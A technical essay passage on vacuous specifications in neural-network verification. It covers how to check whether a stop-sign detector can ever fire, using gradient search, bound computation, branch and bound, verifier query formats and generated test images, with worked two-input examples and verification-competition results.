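Vacuity is a more pressing problem now that language models write specifications as well as code. A person who writes a condition usually has in mind a case that meets it, but a language model may generate a condition without any such case to base it on. Ankireddy and colleagues found that language models often produce vacuous assertions for hardware. They compared eleven earlier tools that use language models for hardware verification, and none checked for vacuity. Their own system, LASA, uses Kupferman and Vardi's results to discard vacuous properties before verification. It gives the language model nine theorems as rules, but several of these concern how long a check takes rather than how to carry one out.

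Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, studied specifications that language models wrote for Rust programs. Each specification has a precondition on the program's inputs and a postcondition on its output. To detect an impossible precondition, they checked whether the verifier, Verus, could prove it equivalent to "false". To detect an empty postcondition, they checked whether Verus could prove it equivalent to "true".

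Of 7,081 contracts that Verus had accepted, about 0.1 per cent had a provably impossible precondition. When empty postconditions are included, 104 contracts (1.5 per cent) failed. This is far below IBM's 20 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues test each contract by itself, so they find only preconditions that no input could meet in any program. The IBM researchers counted properties that were vacuous in a particular design, including many whose conditions look reasonable when read alone. A silent detector is like the IBM cases, because "there is a stop sign ahead" is a sensible condition in general but may be impossible to meet for a particular network and input region.

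The 0.1 per cent is also a lower limit, because Wang and colleagues count a precondition as impossible only if Verus proves that it is. They stress that a failed proof does not show that the precondition is possible. Similarly, if a neural verifier returns "unknown" in the detector-only check, that does not show that the detector can fire. A complete verifier avoids this problem if it has enough time.

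Wang and colleagues also required witnesses when they measured how well test cases reveal faulty contracts. They deliberately made some conditions stricter, and kept a stricter condition only if Verus confirmed a concrete case that still met it. They also reviewed 61 suspicious contracts from their benchmark's reference answers and judged six to be vacuous. A reference specification that experts share and reuse can therefore be vacuous too, which matters for the proposal by Xie and colleagues that regulators issue reference detectors.

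Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, test specifications for Java programs. Of 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition. To test a precondition, they collect inputs on which the program is known to work and use the verifier to try to prove that the precondition admits each one. The share admitted is a score called PreCorr. A precondition that no input can satisfy scores 0.

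Misu and colleagues' score for postcondition correctness shows why the separate test is necessary. The score measures whether, if the precondition admits the input, the postcondition holds on known correct results. This condition holds automatically when the precondition rejects the input, so a specification with an impossible precondition gets a perfect postcondition score. Misu and colleagues rely on PreCorr to detect such specifications.

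They also guard against contradictory assumptions, which can arise when a specification uses helper functions with their own contracts. For each check, they ask the verifier to prove a statement and, separately, its negation. They discard the check if the verifier proves both, because the assumptions must then contradict each other. The same method works for a detector, since "*D* implies *S*" and "*D* implies not *S*" can both hold over a region only if *D* is never true there. An engineer whose tool accepts only complete properties could therefore identify a detector that never fires by also proving the property with the opposite conclusion, "the controller accelerates". The detector-only check gives the same information with one fewer network to analyze.

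### A learned detector has no fixed meaning

In a chip, the designers define a signal on a wire to mean "request", so when a model checker finds a reachable state in which that signal is on, it has found a request. But a detector's condition *d*(*x*) ≥ *t* is only a learned estimate of whether there is a stop sign ahead, and the estimate can be wrong.

A model checker examines only states that the system, as its engineers describe it, can reach from its starting point. A region of pixel values can include images that no camera would ever record, so the witness may be one of them.

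*K*3 on *R*2 shows that a property can pass every check so far and still be far from its purpose. *K*3 accelerates at every genuine stop sign, yet the verifier proves the property on *R*2, because wherever *K*3 accelerates in that region the detector's score is at most 0.7, below the threshold of 0.8. The detector-only check finds the witness (0.85, 0), and the controller-only check finds an acceleration at (0, 0.85). The proof is not vacuous by the formal definition. But on *R*2 the detector fires only when *x*1 exceeds *x*2 by at least 0.8, so the proof concerns how the car behaves around objects that are very red and hardly octagonal.

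In the study by Wang and colleagues, most of the faulty conditions could come true but were wrong in some other way. Vacuity checks flagged 104 accepted contracts, while tests on concrete inputs and outputs flagged 1,672, about sixteen times as many. The study examined contracts for Rust programs, so the ratio itself does not carry over to neural detectors, but it suggests that such faults may greatly outnumber vacuous conditions.

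The counterpart of PreCorr for a detector is to run the detector on known stop signs from the verified region. The section "Judging whether the detector fires on the right inputs" starts from this test. On *R*2, the clearest sign, (0.85, 0.85), scores only 0.7, so the test would reveal the failure that both replacement checks miss.

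## Searching for an input that makes the detector fire, or proving there is none

The detector-only check asks whether the verified region *R* contains an input *x* with *d*(*x*) ≥ *t*. One such input, a witness, settles the question, and there are cheap ways to look for one. Proving that no witness exists takes a verifier and sometimes hours of computing. An engineer can save time by taking four steps in order of cost:

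1. Run the detector on labelled data that lies inside *R*.
2. Search *R* for higher scores by gradient ascent.
3. Compute an upper bound on the score over *R*.
4. Run a complete verifier.

The first two steps can only find an input that makes the detector fire, the third can only prove that no such input exists, and the fourth can do either. The engineer can stop as soon as any step succeeds.

Leaving the controller out makes the problem much smaller. Each ReLU neuron can be on (passing its sum through) or off (outputting 0), so every extra neuron can double the number of cases. For the traffic-sign networks of Xie and colleagues, a search over the detector and classifier together may have to cover up to 2⁵¹ combinations, about two quadrillion, compared with 32,768 for the detector alone. If the detector and controller share their first layers, the query must include those layers.

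### Labelled data inside the region

The engineer should run the detector on images both with and without stop signs, because any input that makes the detector fire is a witness, whatever it shows. On *R*2, for example, the witness (0.85, 0) is not a stop sign.

Each image needs the same preprocessing as in the deployed system, and its values must lie within the limits of the region. If the region consists of small changes to one photograph, the unchanged photograph is the first input to try. If no recorded image lies in the region, this step can't show whether the detector can fire there, but the lack of images suggests that the region may be badly chosen. Trying random inputs from the region also takes little compute, and "Measuring how much of the region the detector covers" explains what they can show.

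### Gradient ascent on the score

The *gradient* of the score gives how much the score changes when each input number changes slightly. Gradient ascent starts from an input in *R* and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that raises the score. If a step leaves *R*, the search moves the input back to the nearest point in *R*, which is called projection. When *R* sets a range for each number, projection replaces any number outside its range with the nearest limit. Each run ends when the score reaches the threshold or the steps run out, and the search then starts again from another input.

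Verification researchers usually call this method projected gradient descent (PGD), since they often use it to reduce a quantity. The search can use many starting points. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark whose designers looked for counterexamples by taking 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points.

Three searches on *R*2 = [0, 0.85]², each changing the inputs by up to 0.1 per step, end differently:

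| Start | End | Final score | Does the detector fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | (0.85, 0) | 0.85 | Yes |
| (0.6, 0.7) | (0.85, 0.85) | 0.7 | No |
| (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | No |

When the search starts at (0.5, 0.3), only the second term of the score, ReLU(*x*1 − *x*2), is positive, so the search raises *x*1 and lowers *x*2 until it reaches the witness. When it starts at (0.6, 0.7), only the first term is positive, so it raises both numbers and gets stuck in the corner. It would have to lower *x*2 to reach the witness, but the score stays at 0.7 until *x*2 falls below 0.15. When it starts at (0.2, 0.5), both terms are zero and small changes don't affect the score, so it never moves.

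On *R*1 = [0, 0.7]², the search from (0.5, 0.3) ends at (0.7, 0) with a score of 0.7. The search from (0.6, 0.7) on *R*2 ended with the same score, although *R*2 contains a witness and *R*1 does not. A failed search therefore does not prove that the detector is silent throughout a region. In general, testing and attack methods handle one input at a time, so they can never exhaust the search space, as Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*.

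Gradient search is useful but unreliable, as the 2026 verification competition shows. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, ran a gradient search followed by a bound calculation. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, while the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, found 1,182. But one benchmark in that track, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient search. SuperSimple found none of these, and alpha-beta-CROWN found 45.

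If the detector's last operation is a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, the search should maximize the value before the sigmoid, because the gradient of the score itself can be too small to follow when the score is close to 0. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a value of about 1.386 before the sigmoid.

### An upper bound on the score

An upper bound on the score that lies below the threshold proves that the detector cannot fire. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, calculates the largest value that each neuron could take, working through the network one neuron at a time.

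On *R*1, both inputs range from 0 to 0.7. The sum *x*1 + *x*2 − 1 is therefore at most 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and the difference *x*1 − *x*2 is at most 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. Adding the two gives an upper bound on the score:

> 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1

This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the answer is "unknown". The highest score on *R*1 is really 0.7. The bound is too high because the first term reaches its maximum when *x*2 is 0.7, and the second when *x*2 is 0. Interval bounds treat each term separately, even though *x*2 cannot have both values at once.

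More precise methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. CROWN, the method underlying alpha-beta-CROWN, places a straight line above each ReLU that may be on or off. On *R*1, the first term is at most 2/7 × (*x*1 + *x*2), and the second is at most ½ × (*x*1 − *x*2 + 0.7). When these two bounds are added, part of the effect of *x*2 cancels, and the largest value of the sum on *R*1 is 0.9. That is closer to 0.7 but still above the threshold, so the answer is still "unknown".

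A tool that only computes bounds will often stop here. In the competition's main track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison somewhat understates what simple bounds can prove, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the tasks that CROWN could prove immediately.

### Splitting the region

Bounds become tighter on smaller regions. Cutting *R*1 in half at *x*2 = 0.35 and computing interval bounds for each half gives:

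| Part of *R*1 | First term at most | Second term at most | Bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| *x*2 from 0 to 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| *x*2 from 0.35 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Both halves have a bound below 0.8, and together they cover *R*1, so the detector is silent on *R*1.

This method is called *branch and bound*. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and, if the bound is too high, splits the region and repeats the process on each part. It discards a part once its bound falls below the threshold and stops if it finds a witness. Zhang and colleagues describe branch and bound as the leading approach, used by both alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou.

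The bounds depend heavily on where the verifier cuts. If it cuts *R*1 at *x*1 = 0.35 instead, the half with low *x*1 has a bound of 0.4, but the other half still has a bound of 1.1. The verifier may also need more splits when the true maximum is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.72, the detector would still not fire, but a bound of 0.75 would no longer prove it, and the verifier would have to split both halves again.

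Splitting the range of an input works well when there are only a few inputs. An image has thousands, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead, treating a neuron being on and being off as separate cases. On *R*1, if the first neuron is off, the score is the second term, which is at most 0.7. If the first neuron is on, *x*1 + *x*2 is at least 1, so *x*2 must be at least 0.3. The difference *x*1 − *x*2 is then at most 0.4. The first term is also at most 0.4, so the bound on the score is 0.8. That reaches the threshold, so the verifier also has to split on the second neuron. If both neurons are on, the score is 2*x*1 − 1, which is at most 0.4. If only the first is on, the score is *x*1 + *x*2 − 1, also at most 0.4. The score stays below 0.8 in every case, which again proves that the detector can't fire on *R*1.

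Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, work through a similar example. They want to prove that the output of a small network is never above 0, but the first upper bound is 1. With one neuron off, the bound drops to −1, which proves that case. With the neuron on, the bound is 0.5, and their tool needs one more deduction to finish the proof.

Splitting on neurons always gives an answer eventually, because once the verifier has fixed every neuron as on or off, standard methods can decide exactly whether the remaining linear function reaches the threshold. Good bounds usually rule out most combinations early.

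Because there can be so many cases, researchers also work on the order in which verifiers explore them. Zhang and colleagues first examine the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, and report speedups of up to 80 times on a set of small colour images. Their method helps most when a counterexample exists, so in a detector-only check it should help most when the detector can fire. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) trained a program to choose which neuron to split on next, which reduced Marabou's average running time by 6 to 56 per cent.

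### Why some detectors are very hard to check

No known method answers the detector-only query quickly for every ReLU network. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives a proof that fits the detector-only check closely. It starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "*A* or *B* or not *C*", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Wurm shows how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network:

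- Each input is a number from 0 to 1 and represents one variable of the formula.
- Two neurons represent the variable and its negation. Each has a value between 0 and 1, and at most one of them can be above 0.
- A group of neurons for each clause adds up the values of its three parts and caps the result at 1.
- The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1, and otherwise it is lower.

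If the network is a detector with a threshold of 1, it can fire exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for checking whether any given detector can fire would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. The proof needs only one network and a simple range for each input, so the check is still hard without the controller.

Wurm also shows why a claim that the detector can fire is easy to check. Given a list of which neurons are on and which are off, a computer can quickly find a suitable input by solving the remaining linear equations and inequalities. There is no known equivalent for showing that no input makes the detector fire, and a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

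These results describe the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft each have 300 neurons, which gives about 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations, but the best tools in the 2026 competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task.

### What each result means

| Result | What the engineer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Witness, confirmed on the deployed detector | The detector can fire in *R*, but the input may not be a stop sign and may be the only one that works |
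| Proof of silence (UNSAT, or an upper bound below *t*) | The detector fires nowhere in *R*, so the original property holds vacuously |
| Failed search of data, random inputs or gradients | Nothing about silence |
| "Unknown" | Nothing about silence; a tighter bound or more splitting may settle it |
| Timeout | Nothing about silence; a longer run or another tool may settle it |

If the check returns "unknown" or times out, the detector may still be silent, so the engineer should treat the proof of the original property as unexplained. If the check proves that the detector is silent, the next step is to find the cause, as described in "Finding the cause of a silent detector, repairing it and recording the result".

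Some tools report UNSAT without proving it. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports UNSAT if the values it has found rule out a violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer who needs proof that no input makes the detector fire has to know which method produced the answer.

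Verifiers can also give wrong answers. You can catch a wrong witness by running the detector on it, but an UNSAT answer comes with no input to test. In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from alpha-beta-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT. Running a second, independently written verifier gives some protection. Marabou can also produce a proof of an UNSAT answer for a separate program to check, with the `--prove-unsat` option.

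Mistakes in the query can also give a misleading result. The query might reverse the inequality or use the wrong output. If it sets the lower limit for an input above the upper limit, the region is empty and the verifier correctly returns UNSAT for any detector. A simple test is to lower the threshold below a score that some input in the region is known to reach. On *R*1, the point (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.4, so the same query with a threshold of 0.3 must return SAT. If it returns UNSAT, the query or the tool is faulty.

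### How rounding can create or hide a witness

Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds most numbers, so a verifier's result may not hold for the deployed detector when the score is very close to the threshold.

The two-input detector shows this at (0.85, 0.05). The first term is 0 and the second is 0.85 − 0.05, so the exact score is 0.8 and the detector should fire. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the score comes out as 0.7999999999999999, so the detector does not fire. In 32-bit arithmetic, which many neural networks use, the score rounds to the stored value of 0.8, and the detector fires.

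Tolerances can have the same effect. With the competition's output tolerance of 0.0001, an input that scores 0.79995 would count as a witness. A tolerance on the inputs is worse because it enlarges the region. On [0, 0.79995]², the highest score is 0.79995, so the detector never fires. If a tool lets inputs exceed the limit by 0.0001, it can return (0.80005, 0), which makes the detector fire but lies outside the region.

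Earlier editions of the competition allowed tolerances of this kind, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain. In 2026 the organisers tolerated only small errors in the outputs, and they did not treat a counterexample that relied on this tolerance as evidence that another tool's UNSAT answer was wrong. They add that even their fixed reference program rounds numbers, so no such test can settle borderline cases for every computer.

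The threshold can also change during translation. If the deployed detector requires 0.8 after a sigmoid and the engineer removes the sigmoid for the verifier, the new threshold is about 1.3863. Rounding it down to 1.38 lets the verifier return an input whose deployed score is 0.799, which is too low to fire the detector, while rounding it up to 1.39 may exclude a real witness.

The engineer should confirm every witness on the deployed detector, with the same software, number format and preprocessing. A camera usually records each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels, but a verifier may choose a value between two levels. If the property is about real camera images, the engineer should round the witness to the nearest levels, check that the rounded input is still inside the region, and run the detector on it.

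If a witness fails this test, the detector may still be able to fire. The engineer can search again with a slightly higher threshold, such as 0.81, for an input that makes the detector fire by a clear margin. A proof of silence is also safer if it shows that the score stays well below the threshold. On *R*1, the bound of 0.75 leaves a margin of 0.05, far more than any rounding error in such a small network.

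VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the choice of arithmetic explicit. If a network's numbers are declared as `float32`, the verifier's answer should hold for 32-bit calculations. Roy and colleagues also provide the type `real`, which lets a verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact. They acknowledge that the answer may then be wrong for the deployed network.

### Writing the query for current tools

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query for *R*1 looks like this, after an opening line that states the version of the format:

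```
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.7))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.7))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 0.8))
```

The first block declares a detector with two inputs and one output. The next four lines define the region, and the last line requires the detector to fire. If the detector has separate "yes" and "no" outputs, the last line should instead require the "yes" output to be at least as high as the "no" output.

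The file does not contain the network's weights, which the user supplies separately in ONNX, a common format for storing neural networks. In the 2026 competition, all the tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, took their networks in ONNX and their queries in VNN-LIB. Most could read VNN-LIB 2.0 and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not recognise. A detector-only query needs only one network, so an engineer can also write it in version 1.0.

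For Marabou, Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, gives a command that takes the two files:

```
./Marabou detector.onnx can-fire.vnnlib
```

Marabou also has a Python interface. The user loads the detector with `Marabou.read_onnx`, sets the limits of each input with `setLowerBound` and `setUpperBound`, and gives the output a lower bound of 0.8. Solving this query carries out the detector-only check.

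Vehicle is a higher-level language that translates readable properties into queries for a verifier. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, a page of its manual, explains that a property can begin with "exists" as well as "for all". The check for *R*1 can therefore be a property in its own right:

```
@network
detector : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
canFire : Bool
canFire = exists x .
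  x ! 0 >= 0.0 and x ! 0 <= 0.7 and
  x ! 1 >= 0.0 and x ! 1 <= 0.7 and
  detector x ! 0 >= 0.8
```

Here, "true" means that the detector can fire, and Vehicle reports the witness. Vehicle can currently run only Marabou directly, but it can also export queries in VNN-LIB format. By default, it checks every property in a file, so an engineer who puts `canFire` in the same file as the safety property will run both checks each time.

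None of these tools appears to run the detector-only check unless the user asks for it. Vehicle's manual page doesn't describe an automatic check for vacuity, and neither do the teams' descriptions of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition.

### How large a detector the tools can handle

The verification competition gives the best recent picture of what the tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of tasks. In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 30 sets. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the 2026 main track, or 94 per cent. Its results on six of the sets show how much difficulty varies:

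| Task set | Parameters in each network | Numbers in each input | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
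| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When only the detector is being checked, a counterexample is an input that makes it fire, and a proof shows that no such input exists. Difficulty does not depend on network size alone. The tool solved every task for the largest network, VGG-16, but failed on more than a third of the tasks for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The traffic-sign networks use weights restricted to +1 and −1, and no tool proved any property of them. An engineer with such a detector might find an input that makes it fire, but would have little chance of proving that none exists.

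The closest match to a stop-sign detector is a set of 72 tasks based on YOLO, a well-known object-detection network. Each task asks whether a simplified YOLO network still finds an object, with confidence above a preset threshold, after any small change to the image. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 66 of the tasks. Each proof shows that the detector fires on every image in the range of changes, which is much stronger than finding one image that makes it fire.

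Most of the image tasks involve small changes to a single picture. A region that covers many different road scenes is much larger. It contains more inputs that might make the detector fire, so a witness may be easier to find, but the bounds are looser, so it is harder to prove that the detector never fires.

Timeouts remain common enough to plan for. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 tasks for six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, 2,994 timed out. For one network, 14 per cent timed out. According to Vehicle, a query takes longer the closer the network is to the boundary between satisfying and not satisfying it. A detector whose highest score is close to the threshold is therefore likely to be among the hardest to check.

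## Judging whether the detector fires on the right inputs

A witness proves that the detector can fire, but not that it fires on stop signs. The engineer therefore has to compare the *firing set*, the inputs in the region that make the detector fire, with inputs known to be stop signs.

### A witness that is not a stop sign

On *R*2 = [0, 0.85]², we can make this comparison exactly. The detector fires only in the triangle with corners at (0.8, 0), (0.85, 0) and (0.85, 0.05). It misses every genuine sign because their scores range from 0.6 to 0.7, below the threshold of 0.8.

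*K*3 accelerates when *x*2 is above 0.5. It passes non-vacuously on *R*2 even though it accelerates at every genuine sign there. It also accelerates at the clearest sign, (1, 1), which lies outside *R*2 but inside *R*3 = [0, 1]². The detector fires at (1, 1), so *K*3 fails on *R*3.

Reversing *K*3's rule gives a controller, *K*5, with *a* = 0.5 − *x*2. *K*5 brakes at every genuine sign, but it fails on *R*2 because it accelerates at (0.85, 0), where the detector fires. On *R*2, the verifier proves the property for a controller that accelerates at every genuine sign and refutes it for one that brakes at every genuine sign. Both answers are correct for the property as written, because no genuine sign in *R*2 makes the detector fire.

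### Noise and adversarial inputs

With real images, a meaningless witness may look like random noise. It may also be an *adversarial example*, an ordinary picture with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. For example, a stop-sign detector might fire on a photograph of an empty road after changes too slight for a person to notice. Gradient ascent on the score is a common way to make such pictures, so an engineer who uses it to look for a witness may well find one. A constraint solver may also return an unnatural image, since it returns any input that satisfies the conditions.

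Xie and colleagues show how much this matters for counterexamples. Their property P2 is the one that requires confident answers on images that an autoencoder accepts as familiar. For a digit classifier *f*, an autoencoder *g* and a digit *c*, it is:

> {true} *y*1 ← *f*(*x*), *y*2 ← *g*(*x*) {if *y*2 differs from *x* by at most ε at every pixel, and the highest score in *y*1 is the one for *c*, then the confidence is above δ}

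The confidence is the score for *c* minus a tenth of the sum of the other nine scores. A second version, P2′, leaves out the autoencoder and requires high confidence on every image that *f* classifies as *c*.

None of the P2′ counterexamples the researchers found looked close to the original digits, and many were random noise. They describe the two P2 counterexamples they print as much more meaningful, but they do not report how many P2 counterexamples resembled digits. The comparison therefore shows that such a guard can help, but not how reliably.

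Abu Zaid and colleagues saw the same contrast with a different kind of model. Without the model, the verifier returned noise. When they restricted the search to the most typical 1 per cent of images according to the model, the counterexamples resembled a 7 and an 8. They note that autoencoders give similar-looking results but do not let the user choose what share of realistic images to include. An autoencoder's limit ε only bounds the reconstruction error, which has no fixed relation to how common an image is.

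### A guard needs its own check

An engineer can add the same kind of guard to the stop-sign property. If *e*(*x*) is the autoencoder's rebuilding error, the property becomes:

> for all *x* in *R*, *d*(*x*) ≥ *t* and *e*(*x*) ≤ ε together imply *a*(*x*) ≤ 0

The antecedent now depends on two neural networks, and the property is vacuous if no input meets both conditions. Checking the detector alone can't rule this out.

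Suppose most training objects in the two-input example are about as red as they are octagonal. A simple autoencoder could then replace both numbers with their average. Its error on each number is half the difference between *x*1 and *x*2. With ε = 0.1, the guard accepts every genuine sign and rejects the witness (0.85, 0), whose error is 0.425.

But every input in *R*2 that makes the detector fire has an error of at least 0.4, so the guard rejects them all. The guard accepts other inputs in *R*2, such as (0.5, 0.5), but the detector doesn't fire on any of them. Adding the guard therefore removes the meaningless witnesses but makes the property vacuous on *R*2. As a result, *K*1, which always accelerates and failed on *R*2 without the guard, now passes.

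On *R*3 the same guard works well. *K*3 still fails at (1, 1), which meets both conditions. *K*5 fails without the guard because the detector fires at (1, 0), but passes with it. This pass is meaningful because *K*5 brakes at (1, 1) and would accelerate at other inputs in the region.

The query for the new check contains the limits of the region and the conditions *d*(*x*) ≥ *t* and *e*(*x*) ≤ ε, and leaves out the controller. If the answer is UNSAT, the engineer can test each condition alone to see whether one of them is impossible or they only conflict with each other. For P2, whose antecedent also includes the classifier's answer, the engineer must look for an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well and that *f* classifies as *c*. Xie and colleagues did not need this check because every P2 task produced a counterexample.

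A guard can also accept the wrong inputs. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs arbitrarily far from all its training data. It learns a flat surface that runs close to the data, and it rebuilds every point on that surface exactly. They show the same problem for a simple ReLU autoencoder whose training data lie on a diagonal line. The averaging autoencoder above also has this fault, since it rebuilds (10, 10) without error. Limits on the pixel values exclude such distant points, but Bouman and Heskes also found that autoencoders can rebuild inputs in the gaps between groups of training data, which may lie within the limits.

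Lowering ε may not solve the problem. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes an autoencoder, trained only on images of the digit 0, that rebuilt some images of other digits with less error than at least 48 per cent of the zeros in the test set. Setting ε low enough to reject those images would also reject at least 48 per cent of the zeros.

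### How strong a witness is

How much a witness shows about the detector depends on where the input came from:

| Input on which the detector fires | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Any point in the region | The detector is not silent | Whether the input is a sign, or could ever occur |
| A realistic generated image in the region | The detector can fire on a plausible scene | Whether the image really contains a sign |
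| A held-out labelled photograph in the region | The detector recognises at least one genuine sign | How many other signs it misses |

A held-out photograph is one the detector was not trained on. The detector may have memorised its training images, so firing on one is weaker evidence. The photograph must also lie in the verified region, because the proof does not cover signs outside it.

Generated images rank lower because a realistic picture may not show what the engineer asked for. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio, 2022) examined five programs that generate test inputs for image classifiers. Automated checks classified 84 per cent of the inputs as valid, meaning recognisable as part of the classifier's subject matter, but some valid inputs no longer had the expected label. The checks agreed with 220 human assessors 78 per cent of the time,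 so the 84 per cent figure is uncertain.

On *R*2, the two-input detector offers only the weakest kind of witness. On *R*3, it also fires on a genuine sign, (1, 1).

### Generating images that meet the condition

If few labelled photographs are available, an engineer can generate images that are meant to satisfy the antecedent. *RBT4DNN* is the most detailed study of this approach. It covers 23 requirements across four image collections (handwritten digits, faces, simulated driving scenes and ImageNet). One requirement is very similar to the stop-sign property: if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the controller must not accelerate.

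The method has four steps:

1. Label the training images with the terms used in the requirements, such as "in the same lane".
2. Select the images that meet the requirement's precondition, which is its "if" part.
3. Use them to fine-tune a diffusion model, a network that creates images from text.
4. Prompt the model with the precondition, run the controller on the resulting images and check its output.

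Fine-tuning matters because the original image model, given the same prompts, produced scenes with cars driving the wrong way and changes in the camera's viewpoint. The researchers trained a separate version for each precondition, which took about 50 to 80 minutes on average, depending on the collection.

For each requirement, they generated ten batches of 100 images. To measure how often the images met their preconditions, they trained classifiers to recognise the individual terms and combined their outputs. Across 19 requirements on the first three collections (ImageNet was a separate case study), 91.9 per cent of the images met their preconditions. The average was about 95 per cent for faces but 82.3 per cent for driving scenes, where individual requirements ranged from 65 to 97 per cent.

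In each of the ten cases with the most failures, several of the researchers also independently examined 30 images on which the controller or classifier under test had failed. They judged all the images realistic, but a realistic image does not guarantee that the failure is real. In one case, the requirement was to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres in front. The controller failed it on about 11 per cent of the generated images, but all 30 that the researchers examined did have a vehicle that close, so the controller had good reason not to accelerate.

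They suspected that the image model had not learned the distance accurately. They removed training pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the model again. The controller then failed on only one image in 1,000, and that image did not meet the precondition either.

This review covered only failures. If the controller passes on an image that does not meet the precondition, the pass, like a vacuous proof, gives no evidence that the requirement holds. The match rate for driving scenes was 82.3 per cent, so there may be many such passes, and an engineer who inspects only failures won't find them.

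### When one network judges another

The match rates above come from classifiers, which can make mistakes. *RBT4DNN* therefore tested the classifiers on held-out images labelled as meeting the preconditions. On average, the classifiers agreed with the labels for 98.78 per cent of the digits, 85.22 per cent of the faces and 94.84 per cent of the driving scenes.

For one requirement, about people with eyeglasses and wavy hair, the labels and classifiers agreed only 54.6 per cent of the time. The researchers examined ten images on which they disagreed. Five had wrong labels, since one showed a person without glasses and four showed people without wavy hair. The researchers attribute the low rate to such labelling errors, but these seem to explain only part of it. If those ten images were the only disagreements, there were about 22 test images, and leaving out the five mislabelled ones would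 raise the agreement to only about 71 per cent.

The classifiers accepted about 95 per cent of the generated faces but only 85 per cent of the real photographs labelled as meeting the same preconditions. Wrong labels may explain some of the gap, but the image model may also produce unusually clear examples. If so, a detector could do well on generated images and still miss many real ones.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) reused the driving classifiers to check images after editing the background, the vehicle's colour or other details that should not matter. Across all collections, 93.4 per cent of the edited images still matched their preconditions. The lowest rates were for the green-light requirement, where the classifiers accepted 84.3 per cent of images with a changed background and 71.4 per cent of those with a changed tree density.

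The researchers looked at samples of these images and concluded that the preconditions still held and that the classifiers had underestimated the match rate. They reasoned that the road and surrounding objects had not changed, even where the green light was hard to see in the original picture. That argument is weak where the light was hard to see, because an unchanged scene meets the precondition only if the original did. The controller passed only 36.3 per cent of the tests with changed backgrounds, which shows a fault only if the images met the precondition.

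The same circularity arises when an engineer uses a second detector to confirm a witness. If both detectors were trained on the same images, the second may also respond to very red objects and classify (0.85, 0) as a stop sign, so their agreement would not show that the classification is correct. Training the second detector on different data, as Xie and colleagues recommend for specification networks, makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out.

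Even a group of networks can agree on a wrong answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used nine digit classifiers in place of a human expert to decide whether each of a verifier's counterexamples showed a real mistake by the tested network or a reasonable answer to an ambiguous image. An answer counted as reasonable if at least three of the nine classifiers gave it.

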